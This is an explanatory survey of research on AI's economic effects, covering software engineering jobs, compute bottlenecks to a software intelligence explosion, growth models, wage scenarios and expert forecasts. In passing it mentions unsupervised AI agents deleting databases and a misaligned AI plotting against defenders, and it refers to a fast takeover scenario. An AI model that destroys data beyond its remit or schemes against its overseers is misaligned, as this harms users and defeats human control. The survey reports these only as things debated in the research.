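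### Software engineering as a test case

Software is a hard test for the claim that people will remain necessary, because AI is good at programming, companies have adopted it quickly, and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. AI has shortened the execution, but they argue that the other two parts need people who understand the code, the business and its users.

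They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. AI agents increased the number of lines written eight-fold but the number of software releases by only 30%. A simple model can explain the difference. If writing code takes a share *s* of the work and AI makes it instant, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Earlier studies found that developers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding, which would give a gain of 10% to 156%. A 30% gain corresponds to a share of about 23%. This is only a rough check because releases vary in size and quality, but the numbers fit the idea that people have become the bottleneck.

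Narayanan and Kapoor also reject reports of mass layoffs due to AI. Block, a payments company, blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies report this themselves, so it is weak evidence on its own.

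Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that layoffs may be the wrong thing to count, because employers tend to adjust by hiring fewer people. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If that difference lasted ten years, the workforce would be roughly a quarter smaller than it would be without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create enough new demand to keep engineers in work, as it has since 1950. They also note that the Federal Reserve estimate leaves out self-employed engineers.

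The "won't" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They say today's AI is too unreliable to ship important code without human checks, and that if it becomes reliable, society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms and law. This last point is a recommendation, and competition might push companies the other way. They regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases as exceptions, but they also say that no one has good data on how often people leave AI unsupervised in high-stakes work. They compare the engineer of the future with a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison works as long as engineers can tell when the AI is about to make a serious mistake.

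In July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote titled "What will be left for us to work on?" at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI in few hands, for example by licensing models or banning the release of their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They fear that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that if it failed, an unprepared society would face a sudden shock.

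Narayanan and Kapoor published their most detailed defence in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their account of jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary action. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls were costly but partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months.

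Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. The early internet was less secure, and they recall that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information.

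Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the same essay that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but schools, hospitals and power grids do. This is a difficulty for their position, because if slow diffusion is the normal pattern, attackers will get new capabilities sooner than many defenders can use them. Slow diffusion therefore makes this danger look closer, even though it makes job losses look distant. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that these institutions are poorly defended and that governments have invested too little in protecting them. They also allow that early testing or restricted access could give defenders time. If governments use that time, a few months of delay are more valuable than the essay's contrast between resilience and nonproliferation suggests.

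The AI Futures Project adds that restrictions can make a response easier. A government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and it prefers rules for companies and treaties between countries. It separately objects that a defender gains nothing from a misaligned AI that is plotting against the defender. Resilience may limit the damage from human attackers but not help much against such an AI.

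### Risks that are uncertain or far away

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements could settle whether it would. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, whose probability depends on events that nobody can know in advance. They also think estimates of AI risk have too little basis to guide policy, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model.

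The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more. The Project also notes that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The reply is a good objection to the distinction between uncertainty from lack of knowledge and uncertainty from chance, since a 2% chance of an asteroid strike deserves some preparation whether the uncertainty comes from poor telescopes or from chance. It is a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy, because they do not recommend ignoring such risks. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and build general defences, and they object to burdensome restrictions based on a disputed probability.

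Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to plan for what comes after their scenario, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, though they have never given a figure. It argues that even a distant danger deserves early work, citing climate change, public debt and antibiotic resistance. People could describe those problems decades ahead, so they are not quite comparable to the computer, which nobody could foresee. But people can already describe misaligned AI in some detail, and cheap research now would be sensible even on Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. The project considers them "75% allies" on policy, since both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

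### The word "normal" and what would count against it

Some critics think the word "normal" makes AI sound more acceptable or less important than it is. An interviewer for the magazine Persuasion told Narayanan in 2026 that something on the scale of electricity still felt abnormal, even if it took decades. Narayanan agreed that everyone should take it seriously. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that when machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay may be popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true.

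Lawyers may object instead that "normal" excuses the harm AI already does. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, predicts such misreadings but considers them constructive. It notes that the argument against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed that they oppose treating AI as an exception.

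The September 2025 restatement makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. In their view, anyone who agrees that capabilities affect society through a long causal chain already accepts the thesis, whatever particular effects they expect. They also say that the thesis would still hold if AI could improve itself. So neither a rapid jump in capability nor a slow year would be enough to settle whether the thesis is right.

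Their more specific predictions can be tested. AI that clearly beat well-equipped teams of forecasters, or that could reliably persuade people to act against their own interests, would contradict what they wrote in April 2025. Mass replacement of software engineers would contradict their June 2026 essay. Evidence that companies and governments were routinely handing high-stakes decisions to unsupervised AI would do the most damage to the framework as a whole, because the argument depends on people keeping control at those points.

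## Broad automation without a research-driven explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect far more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and that the economy could then grow ten or more times faster than it does today. But they don't think AI will get there by automating research and development (R&D) first. They set out their alternative in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

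Erdil and Barnett argued that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that it will do many of those jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. They were answering the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were kinds of research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped AI would cure all diseases and "solve energy", and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI's effect on science might surpass everything else.

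### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett start with growth accounting, in which economists divide past growth among its causes. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute about half of that to capital deepening, meaning more and better equipment per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private R&D with about 0.2 of those points. Publicly funded R&D, about a quarter of the total, adds another 0.2 points, based on an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) that it produces a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity. R&D therefore explains about 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Much of the remaining growth in total factor productivity comes from better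 management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D did. Labour matters more than either. One percent more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of one percent more R&D. Employers also spend about twenty times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A company that wants revenue from AI should therefore aim at ordinary work rather than R&D, especially since much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it.

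These figures may understate the value of research, a possibility Erdil and Barnett consider. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues (2020) assume, one percent more R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, only half the effect of labour. But growth accounting records only immediate causes. When a hospital buys a scanner, the purchase counts as capital deepening, although someone had to invent the scanner first. Without new inventions, companies would eventually run out of equipment worth adding.

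A shortage of researchers also limited past research, since they take decades to train and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI could remove that shortage, and the value of past research is a poor guide to the value of a thousand times as much. The accounting is better evidence about where AI companies will earn money over the next few years than about what would drive growth after full automation. It also covers all kinds of research, so it can't measure what would happen if AI research kept producing better AI researchers.

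### Which jobs AI can do first

Erdil and Barnett examined the 14 tasks that O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six of these need only abstract reasoning, in which they included writing, coding and mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks.

| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
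| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, parasites and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of diseases and treatments | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |

The labels are Erdil and Barnett's guesses. Someone who considers planning a study to be mostly reasoning would label the third task differently. Erdil and Barnett also had the language model GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again many tasks needed physical presence or complicated computer use. But the model's guesses are hardly an independent check, and counting tasks doesn't measure how much time or value each one accounts for.

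A larger problem is that medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who work at computers rather than in laboratories. AI research still requires long projects and good judgement about which experiments to run, but there are several reasons to expect AI companies to automate it early. Salaries are high enough to justify AI that is expensive to run. One brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, which is not true of surgery. Few regulations apply, and the companies know the work and have detailed records of it. Programming, a large part of the job, has changed earlier than most other work.

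Based on the task table, AI probably won't automate all of science before it automates many office jobs, but it could still automate most of AI research before most of the economy.

### The limit set by experiments

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a shortage of computing power could slow AI research even if it is automated early. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If an AI company suddenly has millions of artificial researchers but no additional chips, the researchers may have to wait to run experiments.

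How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power, written *σ*. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, if researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and the company then uses 0.7% more computing per researcher, *σ* is 0.7.

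Economists often describe two such inputs with the following formula, here with equal weights:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is research effort. All three equal 1 today. If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as research effort grows. With *K* fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed

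*Y*max = (½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

At an elasticity of 0.7, the exponent is about 2.3 and the ceiling is about 5. At 0.9, the exponent is 9 and the ceiling is 512. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), which has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the research effort | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
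| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |

With ten times the research effort, an elasticity of 0.9 gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1, although progress has a ceiling only at 0.9. The early stages of automated research might therefore reveal little about how far it could go. *AI 2027* needs a progress multiplier of 4 for its superhuman coder, 25 for its superhuman AI researcher and 250 for its superintelligent one. With fixed computing power, an elasticity of 0.7 would allow a multiplier of 4 but not 25. At 0.9 all three are possible in principle, though 250 would take enormous research effort.

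The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.7, it falls to about 2.6 times today's pace if computing has two thirds of the weight, and rises to about 13 times if it has one third. The ceiling limits only the speed of progress, so research could continue at five times today's pace for years. Erdil and Barnett make the stronger claim that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Their claim also requires ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

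### What is known about the elasticity

The figure of 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on developing economies, gives their 2021 estimate for the United States as 0.5 to 0.7 and adds that such estimates concern traditional capital, not AI. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research and used manufacturing as a guide. They also noted that scientists have long had better software and laboratory equipment without any explosion in discoveries. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was unlikely but possible.

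Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing directly. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to check how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought enough extra computing to put the estimate at 2.58, which would mean that the two substitute for each other easily.

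Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

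The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one third of training computing. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, although this number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

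The disagreement between the two estimates at least suggests that a key question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that they often can. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Both inputs then double, and so does the pace of progress, whatever the elasticity. But this does not work if every experiment must be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, because the company will use the same improvements to make its biggest models more capable.

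Davidson observes that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore fell, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because companies were hiring rapidly and the extra researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), however, estimate that algorithms for the initial training of models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that small experiments miss some of the gains.

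Davidson also doubts that manufacturing studies are a good guide. In these studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of researchers to chips many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. A sixfold speed-up would exceed the ceiling of 5, though eight guesses are weak evidence. Over longer periods, companies also reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and estimates of the elasticity are closer to 1.

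Davidson concludes that *ρ* for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of at least 32. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. He says he may not disagree much with Erdil and Barnett's conclusion, since "unlikely" could describe most of that range.

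Even an elasticity of 1 would not guarantee an explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assumed that value and argued that AI's contribution to its own research could overcome diminishing returns. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion at this elasticity is

*φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1.

Here *φ* measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones, *λ* measures how well extra research effort translates into progress, and *γ* is the weight of computing. If *γ* is two thirds, only a third of the benefit of extra research effort remains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the same adjustment, and its estimated return to research falls below the level an explosion requires. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher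 on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing, which corresponds to a similar weight of 0.7.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, treats the existing estimates of the elasticity as inconclusive. To settle the question, it proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

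Another estimate of the feedback's strength, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, AI progress would accelerate without extra staff or chips if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that comes to about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

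Nine percent is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But that figure is an average, and the gain per point appears to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite one estimate of a tenfold improvement. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough.

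### Waves of automation and the GATE model

Erdil and Barnett call their alternative a "general automation explosion". In this scenario, companies build more computing infrastructure, and each generation of AI can do more tasks. AI replaces workers in one kind of job after another over several years or even decades. For a long time it does some tasks better than people but still needs people for others. Growth speeds up greatly only once automation is very broad, and by then everyone has seen several waves of job losses. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume public opinion will stay the same until AI transforms the world. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the decisive events happen inside one company within a few months.

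Epoch AI explored this kind of growth with its *GATE* model (2025). In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, which raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the long-run value of consumption.

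In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were most surprised by how little automation rapid growth required. With their model's default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. At that rate the economy doubles in less than four years. They then added three obstacles at once: investors were unsure how much AI could automate, AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

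These results are consistent with the bottleneck argument, even though GATE's default settings imply an elasticity of only about 0.6 between tasks. Suppose labour is the only input, AI does 30% of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and every worker moves to the remaining 70%. At that elasticity, the economy can do about 2.5 times as much work as before, or 1.7 times as much if workers cannot move. The remaining human tasks still limit the total, but the limit rises each time AI takes over more of them. Investment also keeps adding chips, whereas the argument about AI research holds computing power fixed.

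The model's predictions about investment are much less believable. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project counted as enormous. They consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's central concern, and assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots. It also omits productivity growth unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster. When it announced the model, Epoch AI advised against treating the results as precise predictions.

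GATE shows that broad automation could produce very fast growth without a software explosion, but it is not evidence that one won't happen. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. A shortage of computing for experiments also doesn't imply growth as fast as GATE's. Inference Magazine accepts that this shortage is a bottleneck, and expects AI to add only 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

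### Value, revenue and power

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about growth, research might matter more to people than their accounting implies. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than the revenue it earned or the output it added. Erdil and Barnett can reasonably answer that a cure also needs laboratories, factories and hospitals, and that AI will do most of the work in those too. But that answer concerns where technological progress comes from, and it doesn't make output a good measure of what the progress is worth.

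The fast takeover story depends more on power than on revenue or welfare. A government or company that automated research only in AI, chip design, hacking and weapons might add little to national output but gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Competition could push countries to automate those fields first, even if automating shops and offices would earn more.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen without the visible waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expect. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without improving as much at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Progress inside AI companies would then accelerate while growth and employment looked fairly normal. The acceleration might stall if further progress required abilities that narrow systems lacked. Or it might lead to a method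 that let AI learn any job efficiently, in which case the public would have had little warning.

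## Economists' scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence

If machines take over most work, the income from that work may go to whoever owns the machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how this could happen. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can perform, and they trace output and wages during the transition.

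Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks far smaller than the ones Erdil and Barnett counted. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes recalling theories, speaking and reading students' faces. Korinek and Suh rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground ranks high, although people find it easy, and adding up numbers ranks low. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking exponentially, as computing power has done.

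### The race between automation and capital

Each time the automation frontier advances, plentiful machines can do more of the work, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers what each can earn.

Labour stays scarce until machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks, where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Beyond that point, some workers do tasks that machines also do, so a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with that ratio of capital to labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

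Investment can postpone the fall in wages, because more capital raises the level of automation at which the fall begins. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. They took the dates for full automation from Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Full automation | Output | Wages |
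|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never; a rapid burst, then slow progress | Eventually grows in line with wages | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

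With the paper's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units before the transition to 0.5 after the collapse. The 18% growth rate also depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that, after full automation, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output per year. If it produced 0.3 units and nothing else changed, growth would be 8%.

In this model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it becomes rich while its wages collapse. In a real country, many people own little besides their ability to work. The model shows how much income would shift from labour to capital, but how many people would become poorer depends on who owns the capital and what governments redistribute.

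### Why a limit on complexity matters

Suppose machines can do a share *Φ* of all tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited capital, the highest possible wage is

*w*max = *A* / (1 − *Φ*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *A* is the productivity of labour and capital alike. Korinek and Suh set *σ* at 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. The highest wage is then 100 times *A* when machines can do 90% of tasks, and 10,000 times *A* when they can do 99%. At 100% it drops to *A*, because no one needs a person for anything. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the frontier reaches it on a definite date, and no amount of saving can keep wages up after that. Wages fall earlier in the simulations because real capital takes time to build.

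If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, some tasks always remain for people, but this isn't enough to protect wages. With the paper's parameters, wages grow at twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as that rate is below 9% a year. At faster rates, saving can't keep up with automation and wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh defend the limit on the complexity of tasks people can do by arguing that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. But a society could choose to make the range of human tasks unlimited by reserving jobs such as judge or priest for people. They calculate that a government could keep wages growing in the baseline AGI scenario by slowing automation from about year 14. This would sacrifice little output at first, but eventually almost all the output the economy could have had.

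Both the hopeful and the gloomy results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, labour stops being scarce after about 25 years even under business as usual. Productivity rises so fast when they let AI automate research as well that wages recover from the collapse and keep growing.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect a much slower transition. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 and calls the scarce tasks that hold back output "weak links". In an essay summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.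 US income per person has still kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

If machines could do, in unlimited quantity, all the tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
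| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, but the gain from cognitive labour varies twelvefold across a range of elasticities that economists consider plausible.

In the full model, automation speeds up research, and new ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti use US history to set the strength of this loop. They estimate that machines have improved about 3.6% a year faster than people at the tasks they do. They calculate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950.

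Jones and Tonetti's best-known results come from their draft of January 2026. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been at a constant growth rate. They warned that these numbers would probably change, because they had used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past. In their draft of 29 March, ten weeks later, the gains were 3% and 13%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May, gives 4% and 15%. Growth still accelerates slowly in these later versions.

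Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens in the very long run. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need a person. The two paths are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, whether machines take over the last human tasks determines what happens to wages within 20 years. The models differ mainly in how soon machines reach those tasks, and neither pair of economists can learn that timing from theory.

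The March draft also includes a much faster case, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, or reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's slides. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so by then the equations no longer describe a real economy.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts even faster growth, of at least 30% by 2040. It accepts that weak links limit output, but expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links, and a calibration based on slowly improving human workers would no longer apply. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could easily miss a recent break in the trend. But the robot forecast assumes that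 AI's rapid progress at computer tasks will extend to physical work, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Low and high estimates

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He thought AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in all. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average saving per task. His disagreement with Korinek and Suh is therefore more about what AI will be able to do than about economics. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

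Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put low and high expectations into a single model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. They vary how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 percentage points higher |
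| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About 4% fewer people in cognitive jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

The modest case is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. The 34% gain depends on leaving out rapid progress in robotics, as Korinek and colleagues do.

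They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The paths barely separate before 2028, so a calm labour market today is compatible with all of them. They compare the extreme case with *AI 2027*, but the resemblance is limited. In their model, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still needs physical work and the model omits much of the feedback between research and automation that drives *AI 2027*. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Korinek, Tom Davidson and two co-authors, includes this feedback and derives a condition under which growth becomes explosive.

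### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper, reports a survey that includes economists' own forecasts. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median member of each group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private baselines of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

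The researchers also asked for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. They expected rapid progress to bring major increases in growth and wealth inequality. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) describes the possible growth as the fastest since the Second World War, which is still far below the rates in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

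For employment, the survey asked about the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. The gap between slow and rapid is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 12 million people. Within the rapid scenario alone, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 45.5% to 61.0%, so most of the uncertainty about jobs would remain even with agreement about how fast AI will improve.

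### Growth without a struggle for power

Economic models are useful for finding inconsistent beliefs. Someone who expects wages to stay high even if machines do every task has to give another cause for the high wages, such as jobs reserved for people or very fast productivity growth. The models also make it easier to see which number a conclusion depends on, such as the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's work.

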